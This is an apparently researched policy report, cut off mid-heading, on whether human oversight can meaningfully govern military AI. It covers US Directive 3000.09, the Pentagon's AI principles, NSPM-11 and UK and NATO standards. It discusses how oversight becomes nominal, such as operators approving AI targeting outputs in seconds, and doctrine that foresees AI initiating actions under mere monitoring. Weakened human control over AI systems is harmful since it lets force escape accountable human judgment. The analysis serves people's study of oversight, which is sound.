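# Whether human oversight can meaningfully govern military AI systems that act with little human review

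## What does it mean for a person to oversee a military AI system?

Human oversight of military AI includes every way people set, watch, correct or stop what an armed force's AI systems do. Armed forces use these systems to sift intelligence, propose targets, steer munitions and shoot down incoming missiles. In some of these jobs, the system acts faster than a person can follow. For about a decade, diplomats and researchers argued mostly about weapons that choose their own targets. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the debate has widened since 2023 to include targeting, planning and intelligence software, and reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine drew particular attention to software that advises people on choosing targets.

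Defence ministries respond to concerns about speed by promising that people will stay responsible. How much this promise means depends on what those people can do. Oversight is substantive when a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change what the system does, and answers for the result. It is nominal when it exists on paper but lacks one or more of those conditions. The labels in common use don't reliably distinguish the two.

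### Kinds of system

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The Israeli Harpy drone arguably meets this definition because it has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

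Some autonomous weapons begin engagements without waiting for permission, but a supervisor can halt them. The Pentagon calls these weapons operator-supervised. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, works this way when its operator switches it to automatic mode because more missiles are coming in than a person can track. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gives this example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

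A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The weapon may still do much on its own, including tracking the target, timing the shot and steering the final approach. The operator makes the selection, but people can disagree about how much it covers. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The definition does not settle whether the original selection allows the swarm to hunt them one by one.

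A decision-support system recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. For example, software might scan surveillance footage and give an officer a list of suspected rocket launchers. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) calls for looking at particular uses instead of "AI" in general, and its discussion of decision support separates processing intelligence from nominating targets. Although the software doesn't fire weapons, it can still determine who is attacked if the officer approves whatever is on the list. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, therefore compare autonomous weapons and decision-support systems by how each shapes the human role in decisions to use force.

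An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little instruction along the way. An agent told to keep a unit supplied might check stocks, place orders and rebook transport when a road closes. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for agents that plan, test and execute military actions in several steps, and US Special Operations Command has sought agents for influence work. The Pentagon's categories sort weapons, so it is unclear where AI agents would fit.

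A weapon's category depends on more than its hardware. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission while an operator supervises. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator making the final call on whether to engage or abort, which in practice makes the Altius a semi-autonomous weapon. Different orders or a different software setting could change its category.

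### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system selects targets and uses force without human input. When Human Rights Watch used these terms in 2012, it counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

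The terms roughly match the Pentagon's. "In the loop" is close to "semi-autonomous", and "on the loop" is close to "operator-supervised". But a homing missile is semi-autonomous, and often nobody can call it back after launch. Horowitz would drop the loop language for weapons of this kind because it implies continuous oversight in combat, which even conventional weapons do not have.

People who want tighter control make the opposite complaint, that the label makes weak oversight sound stronger than it is. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) relays accounts, published in 2024, of officers in an active conflict who approved an AI targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. In those accounts, the officers mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic, and neither examined nor understood how the system had classified the person. Those officers were in the loop, as is someone who has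 two seconds, a flashing light and no data. A supervisor on the loop with a clear display and ten minutes to think has far more control than either, even though "on the loop" nominally means less control.

### What substantive oversight requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a more useful test, based on what the overseer is for. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose and sets out four things a person needs to do that reliably. The person must have some action available that would prevent the harm (causal power), know that the harm is coming and which action would prevent it (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). An overseer is effective only if they have all four to a degree that suits the context. The first three together also make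 the person morally responsible, so the definition can be shortened to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The conditions for substantive oversight fit this account with slight adjustment. Information corresponds to epistemic access. Authority corresponds to causal power within an institution, which requires a stop button that works and a position from which the person is allowed to press it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for power that exists only in appearance, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the overseer's interventions by default. A lack of time weakens both conditions. A few seconds' warning is too short for the person to understand the situation, and an override available for only a split second gives them hardly any power to intervene.

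Their definition doesn't include competence, but they doubt that an incompetent overseer could be effective. For military uses, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines competence as adequate domain knowledge, training, awareness of the role's pitfalls, and support. Answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's actions, usually makes overseers more attentive, but an operator who must file a report after every override may stop overriding the system.

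Suppose a drone has circled a road and marked a truck as a rocket launcher, and its operator can press either approve or abort. To oversee this strike meaningfully, the operator needs more than a coloured box and a confidence score. They need the video, some explanation of why the software identified the truck as a launcher, and an idea of what the camera cannot see, such as who is in the house beside the road. They also need enough time to compare the picture with another source. If the launcher may fire within seconds, someone should have decided beforehand what to do in that case. The operator must know what launchers look like from above, what the software tends to mistake for them, and what the law of war permits. They must also resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The abort button must stop the drone, and commanders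 must not treat refusals as obstruction. Afterwards, there should be a record of what the screen showed, and someone should review it.

If any one of these is missing, the others are ineffective. For example, an operator with a working abort button who sees only the coloured box can stop the strike but lacks the information to judge whether they should.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how limiting people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants had up to seven seconds each time to pick an action or reject them all. The screen always displayed six actions, but for some groups a simulated AI had greyed out all except four, two or one. People left with a single action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also felt that they knew less and had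 less to do with causing it. The researchers found no significant difference between having two, four or six options, which suggests that feeling responsible depends on having a real alternative.

The single-option group also made the best decisions, because the simulated AI never greyed out the right answer in the nine scored rounds. This result is awkward for anyone who wants both good outcomes and a responsible human, and Faas and colleagues ask whether oversight should be required where the person adds nothing. The participants were lay people and no lives were at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained crews. Still, the participants faced something close to an approve-or-reject screen under time pressure, and few of them ever rejected everything.

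### Tracking and tracing

The conditions so far describe one person at one post, but a military system involves many people. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what it would take for the whole arrangement to be under meaningful human control, the standard that campaigners and many states urge for weapons. They observed that policy-makers had embraced the principle without a detailed theory of what it meant.

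Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a philosophical account of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia doesn't respond to reasons, and a process instilled by brainwashing isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include the machine and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

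Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on them. For example, the system would register children at the target only if they were there, and would reliably do so if they were. It would also behave differently if the commander's reasons for attacking changed. Good test scores do not establish this. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Similarly, a drone that recognised launchers by the bare ground around them would pass its trials in a desert but fail in a farmyard.

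Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon, then nobody is in control, even though everyone has behaved more or less normally.

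Under the theory, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of the weapon and is culpable for that reason. Meaningful control therefore does not make an attack lawful, a consequence that campaigners may not welcome.

### Three moments of control

Tracing also allows people to exercise control before the decision to fire. They can do so when they design and approve a system and when they authorise a mission, as well as while the system acts. For the drone above, engineers and officials decide what it can recognise and what it does if the radio link fails. A commander chooses the area, the hours and the kind of target. The operator watches and approves or aborts. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that growing autonomy shifts human influence towards design and authorisation, and spreads it over so many people that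 it becomes harder to say who is answerable.

The main dispute in the field is whether the early moments are enough. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile with an AI-guided seeker, used where communications are jammed. A commander authorises force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can overrule it afterwards. Horowitz considers this adequate human judgment, much as with today's radar-guided missiles. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) likewise proposes the term "command" instead of "control" and stresses the chain of decisions leading to deployment. Scholars including Peter Asaro instead hold that a person must make a "near-time decision" to initiate each individual attack.

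Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person need not be close to an act in time or space to control it, but they doubt whether commanders can assess everything such control requires. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to weigh before releasing an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the chance that an enemy tampers with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once. A procedure can require a commander to consider all this, but the commander may still be unable to.

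Whether a person's earlier judgment still holds depends largely on how much the situation can change between the decision and its effect. When a weapon flies for a few minutes over open sea toward warships, very little changes, and the judgment holds up well. Much more can change when the targets are scattered tanks. Horowitz accepts a similar distinction. He expects that an autonomous tank would need much more human oversight than a missile aimed at aircraft, because the tank would meet a great variety of situations and targets. The two camps are therefore closer on easy cases than their slogans suggest. They disagree about what should happen once the situation has changed too much for the person's judgment to apply.

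Human oversight is especially hard to define for influence operations, which are organised attempts to change what a foreign audience believes or does. An AI agent running one would take many small actions, hardly any of which would look serious to a reviewer. The harm is spread across an audience and builds up over time, and there is no single moment of attack for a commander to authorise or an operator to abort.

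## What do US defence rules require of people?

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The deputy defence secretary approved the current version in January 2023, replacing one from 2012. It binds the whole department, from the engineers who design a weapon to the commanders who use it, and covers both lethal and non-lethal weapons. It does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines or anything that isn't a weapon system, so it generally excludes software that only recommends targets and AI agents that run influence operations.

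### Duties on designers, operators and commanders

The directive's best-known sentence requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Because the sentence says only "allow", a weapon complies if it makes judgment possible. Whether anyone then exercises judgment depends on the clauses about training and use.

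More specific requirements support the general one. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Its screens and controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the system's status, and include clear steps for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it.

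These requirements cover much of the information and competence that substantive oversight needs, but they address time far less. The directive sets no minimum period for an operator to consider a target. The closest it comes is its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must let operators step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A designer might think ten seconds or half a second is enough, depending on how fast they expect operators to react.

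People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (orders on when a unit may use force). The armed services must certify that operators have trained to exercise the required judgment, and must review training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and can't do. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a specialised field, must use each weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. They can't let a unit turn on an autonomous mode that still needs approval, even if jamming has cut the radio link to its drones.

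### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, reads the directive as neither prohibiting nor permitting any type of weapon, but only determining which ones need an extra review. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, told reporters in January 2023 that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Still, people inside and outside the Pentagon have taken it for a ban. Kahn recounts that Human Rights Watch described the 2012 version as a moratorium, while some defence leaders saw it as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. In February 2023, Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive as an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

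The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. It sets out how officials can approve weapons that pick and attack targets on their own. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, states that the requirement for human judgment "does not mean that such systems are operating with a human in the loop". It says a person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which then operates on its own. The US government has explicitly required a human in the loop elsewhere. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2024 White House framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

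Pentagon officials nonetheless describe the directive as if it contained a similar rule. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a June 2026 statement by a defence official that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. No clause of the directive requires this.

The statement could still be loosely true, depending on where someone draws the loop. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, if the loop starts with the order to launch, every weapon that a person launches has a human in the loop, even one that then searches for a target for an hour. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was more candid in 2024 when he said he no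 longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before fielding. The first approval comes when a programme has finished maturing its technology. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve, as must the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means any operational use, so sending a prototype into combat counts.

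Four kinds of weapon can skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target materiel (equipment as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting materiel;
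- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by disabling a vehicle's electronics.

These weapons still have to meet the design duty and go through testing and legal review. They only escape the senior officials' check.

The defensive exemptions have some justification, since a ship's gun that shoots down missiles has a narrow job and few civilian objects look like an incoming missile. But they also cover the situations in which a supervisor has the least time to step in. The semi-autonomous exemption has a different weakness. It depends on whether an operator selected the target, not on how carefully, so a weapon is exempt even if its operator approves targets at a glance.

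In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver can last. The waiver covers only the review, so the duties on design, testing and lawful use remain, but senior officials don't check that anyone has fulfilled them. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of a waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, under a provision summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

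### A loitering munition in the flowchart

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Russia deployed one called the V2U in February 2025. According to Just Security, it can reportedly select and attack targets with no link to an operator. Suppose the US Army wanted a similar weapon. An operator would draw a box on a map, set a one-hour limit and launch the munition. It would search the box for a particular model of enemy air-defence launcher and attack the first one it recognised.

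The directive includes a flowchart of four questions for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A yes to any of them exempts the weapon from that review.

1. *Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it meant to work only as a semi-autonomous weapon?* No. The munition is new, and a model of launcher is a type of target, which doesn't count as a specific group that an operator has selected.
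2. *Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend an installation or a crewed platform?* No. It is hunting, and nobody can stop it after launch.
3. *Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles?* No, for the same reasons.
4. *Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?* No. It carries an explosive warhead.

The three officials must therefore review the munition and verify seven points before development. The design must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment when they plan and carry out the munition's use. The main evidence for this would be the box, the time limit and what the operator can learn about the area before launch. The munition must abort its mission when the hour ends or if it drifts outside the box. The officials also consider the risk to things that aren't targets, such as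 a crane lorry that resembles a launcher from above. Finally, they check for protection against failure and tampering, a testing plan, a plan for following the Pentagon's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

If the officials approve the plans, the army can build the munition. Before the army can field it, the officials must approve it again, this time based on evidence. The training, screens and controls must have been shown to support human judgment, and the munition must have been tested in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures. Engineers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. If the officials refuse at either stage, the army may not go ahead.

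The munition would need both reviews again if a new version differed "substantially" from the one the officials approved. Using it in a city instead of open country, or adding supply trucks to its targets, would probably count as a substantial change. It is less clear whether routine software updates would.

A different version of the munition could avoid the review if it had no autonomous mode and instead sent back a picture and waited for an operator to choose the target, because it would then be semi-autonomous. Weapons like the Altius are semi-autonomous only because of how crews use them, so keeping them semi-autonomous depends heavily on the commander's duty not to use them in any other way.

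It is unclear how many weapons have gone through the review. Kahn cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that identified none, and she had seen no evidence by March 2023 that this had changed. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

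### What would breach "appropriate"?

The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. This argument is fair, since a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles needs a very different kind of judgment from a commander sending a munition over a town. A fixed rule, such as one human approval per target, would suit only one of these situations.

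Still, it should be possible to fail a standard. The munition's designers would be in breach if they left out the box and the time limit, because nobody could then hold the attack to the intended place and period. A commander would be in breach for using the munition in a city after officials had approved it only for open country, and a service would be in breach for fielding it without certifying the crews' training. But a more specific clause settles each of these cases, so nobody has to decide what "appropriate" means.

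Suppose the munition complies with every specific clause, and the officials approve a box 50 kilometres wide and a limit of twelve hours. A critic might object that a decision made at launch can't account for everyone who will enter the box overnight. The officials might reply that hardly anyone lives there and that nothing else looks like the launcher. The directive can't settle this disagreement because it sets no maximum area or duration, and no limit on how many attacks can follow from one decision. In practice, the three officials decide whether the level of judgment is appropriate.

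The duty of "appropriate care" has the same problem. It could rule out approving a target after two seconds, but only if a superior or investigator decides that this was careless.

Loosely defined standards can work. Negligence law requires "reasonable care" without defining it exactly, but courts publish their decisions, and over time people learn what counts as reasonable care. The Pentagon doesn't routinely publish its senior reviews, so outsiders have no comparable body of cases to learn from.

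DiNapoli argues that the department already applies meaningful human control in effect, though in a disjointed form. The directive's clauses partly support this. They impose real control when engineers design a weapon and when a commander authorises its use. But if a munition has lost contact with its operator, they provide hardly any control during the attack beyond any limits its designers built in.

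### The five AI Ethical Principles

The directive also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with five principles that the defence secretary adopted in February 2020. The principles cover the department's AI in general, including decision-support systems and AI agents that the directive leaves out.

Three of the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI mainly concern how it builds and tests systems. "Equitable" means the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" means the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data. "Reliable" means each system has well-defined uses and is tested for them throughout its life.

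The "responsible" principle requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. This prevents anyone from passing the blame to software, but it doesn't specify which person answers for which decision.

The "governable" principle requires the department to design AI systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that can be disengaged or deactivated if they show unintended behaviour once deployed. Of the five principles, it bears most directly on control while a system is running. But it doesn't specify whether a person or the system itself must do the stopping. An operator with an off switch would satisfy it, and apparently so would a munition that disarms itself when it leaves its assigned area. The deactivation requirement also covers only unintended behaviour, so it might not apply to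 a system that does exactly what its designers wanted in a situation they didn't foresee.

In 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, issued a memo with six tenets for putting these broad principles into practice. Her first orders, MeriTalk reported, were to set up a working council from across the department, train its members, and write a strategy. The resulting Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 assigned a Department of Defense office to lead each line of work. The tasks, DefenseScoop reported, included giving users and developers a way to report concerns and creating structures for continuous oversight of AI in use. In November 2023 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office added a voluntary toolkit of assessments and worksheets for project teams to use from their first plans through to monitoring after deployment.

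For a team building software to recognise rocket launchers, "governable" might mean writing down what counts as unintended behaviour, naming the person who watches for it once the software is in use, and checking that the software can be switched off.

### How much of this remained in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in a memo that the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force. In a speech that month, he argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than imperfectly aligned AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The principles and tenets formally remained the department's guidance in October 2026, alongside a new AI strategy that prioritises speed, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

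The staff and structures for applying these rules are weaker than the rules themselves. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found 29 of the strategy's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation that had made their parent office report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it still had no charter. The new strategy can't have caused all of these problems, since the council stopped meeting more than a year before the January memo.

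The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Still, a system probably can't be governable if nobody monitors it.

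Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets are in a memo and don't have the standing of a department instruction. The requirement is stricter for weapons, which Directive 3000.09 requires to be consistent with the principles and the strategy. The directive has no equivalent requirement for the decision-support systems that propose targets. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and write a charter, but had done neither by October 22.

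The Pentagon appears to have renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, which an announcement carried by Soldier Systems (2026) describes as supporting Maven, the military's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027, to bring its drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to have powers like those of an armed service. The current directive gives only one combatant command, Special Operations Command, the duties of designing and testing weapons, certifying training and submitting weapons for review. If the new command developed its own weapons, the department would need to extend those duties to it.

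### AI that starts the action

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at, but did not publish the new version. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It predicts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

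Under the doctrine, forces must also avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide any.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But Directive 3000.09 would let the department change that practice after a senior review. The assurance also depends on which decisions count as critical. If AI reroutes a drone for a second look at a building and then moves that building up the target list,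 the officer who later approves the strike is still in the loop, even though software made several of the decisions that led to it.

The doctrine doesn't override the directive, so a new autonomous weapon would still need approval. The doctrine may have more effect on the work before a strike, where AI could start many actions that don't need a senior review because they don't involve firing a weapon.

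### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It requires all the AI they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it seeks to ensure that no supplier can disable a system that troops depend on. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed".

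In one way this definition goes further than the 2020 principle of "governable", because it covers outcomes as well as behaviour and doesn't limit correction to switching a system off. But it doesn't state who must be able to act, or how soon. On a strict reading, people must be able to control a weapon during the attack, so a missile that nobody can recall is not controllable. On a loose reading it is, because engineers can study where it hit and correct the software before the next launch. The updated directive could settle which reading applies to weapons.

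NSPM-11 also states that commanders remain accountable, but the obligations it lists in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not the use of force. The memorandum rescinds an earlier one and its associated guidance. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* identifies the earlier memorandum as a Biden-era one from October 2024. The rescinded guidance appears to include the framework with the in-the-loop rule for nuclear weapons. NSPM-11's public text has no such rule, though it calls for a classified annex.

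The memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to warn of the risks of a rapid update (Gallego, 2026). He asked what safeguards there would be if the update sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz was less worried, and told NOTUS that the military would put reliability first. Horowitz also thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

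In early December 2026, three months after the deadline for an update, the latest public version of the directive was still the one from January 2023. Vincent's report of December 2 on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare doesn't mention a new one. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the law requires the department to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, and to explain why.

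## How do allied and international standards define human control?

Britain, NATO and the states negotiating in Geneva describe human control of military AI in wording much like that of the United States. Each standard's wording matters, as do who must follow it and whether it covers software as well as weapons.

### Britain's "meaningful human control"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers nearly all of the ministry's AI. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, but JSP 936 also applies to surveillance software that recognises objects, tools that suggest courses of action, and language models used in personnel work. It exempts search engines and low-risk office tools.

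The Cove, a professional development site run by the Australian Army, describes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight". Britain's Ministry of Defence uses more ambitious wording. It bases its policy on "meaningful human control", the term campaigners use, and says people exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

The addition makes the term less strict than it sounds. JSP 936 allows human involvement at any stage from design to use, and it accepts limits on place, time and function as ways to constrain a system. It sets no minimum for what an operator must do during an attack. It also has no list of forbidden systems, because the ministry thinks compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than on what the job is. For weapons, the resulting standard is close to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

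JSP 936 is much more specific about who answers for a system. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all of them have now done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Every agreed use of a system must have a statement of where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. The organisation must also identify who is responsible for contributing factors, such as the correctness of the training data. When a system moves from development into service, the receiving organisation's senior officer must understand and accept the risk. These rules address the problem of programmers and commanders each thinking the other is responsible for the weapon's limits.

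Teams must assess ethical risk at the outset and after any major change. They must analyse how people and AI divide the work in every mode, and show that people remain in control of the effects. Each year, every organisation's board sends one of the ministry's top civil servants an assurance statement backed by auditable evidence.

For a loitering munition that searches a box on a map for an hour, a British team would have to record that human involvement consists of drawing the box, setting the time limit and deciding to launch. It would also have to name the person accountable for the weapon's use and then rate the ethical risk. A senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister, approves projects rated critical, while the organisation itself approves those rated minor or moderate. But the rating assumes that safeguards work as intended. If the team added an operator's check as a safeguard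 and the operator approved everything, the project could get a lower rating than it deserved, and a more junior official might approve it.

The ministry also describes much of JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state". A project team that can't meet a requirement may adapt it, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk.

### Will Britain let AI choose targets?

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that defence ministers were re-examining whether people should always choose targets. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, favoured keeping a human in the loop as a rule, but wanted forces to be able to remove that person "when required". He argued that Britain's adversaries wouldn't care about keeping one.

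The report describes a debate, not a decision. Carns insisted that these views fitted existing policy, and they probably do. The 2022 policy requires context-appropriate human involvement "in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", which implies that Britain may have such weapons. Legal experts told the newspaper that no specific UK commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that removing people could strain the law on responsibility, foreseeability and civilian protection.

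Britain told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The statement, quoted by the Financial Times, defines these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. By that definition, a missile that picks its own target isn't fully autonomous if Britain considers the human involvement appropriate. Britain could therefore field weapons that most people would call autonomous without contradicting its statement.

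The UK's stated commitment to context-appropriate human involvement has survived a change of prime minister. Defence minister Luke Pollard recently repeated it in answer to a parliamentary question, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The rules for applying it may still change. *The Defence Investment Plan*, which the Ministry of Defence published in June 2026, promises new policy frameworks for dependable and responsible AI, along with more than £5 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. It gives a leading role on regulation to the Uncrewed Systems Centre, whose main job is to help the forces adopt these systems. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, from the campaign group Drone Wars, reports that the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with a new expert group.

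### NATO and borrowed software

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, adopted in October 2021, cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principle on responsibility calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, in almost the same words as the Pentagon's 2020 principle. Like the Pentagon's, it applies to military AI in general. It is a policy commitment, not a treaty obligation, and doesn't specify what a person must be able to do while a system runs.

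In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence said a NATO review board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Certification would be particularly useful when one ally's forces rely on another's software. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's AI. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australia hasn't published a standard that would answer the question, and in practice its commanders follow whichever one the partner built into the tool.

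Before British forces use foreign AI, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. Checking this will take more work as Britain shares more AI with its partners. Britain signed AI agreements with Ukraine and the United States in August and September 2026, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026).

### "Control" or "care"

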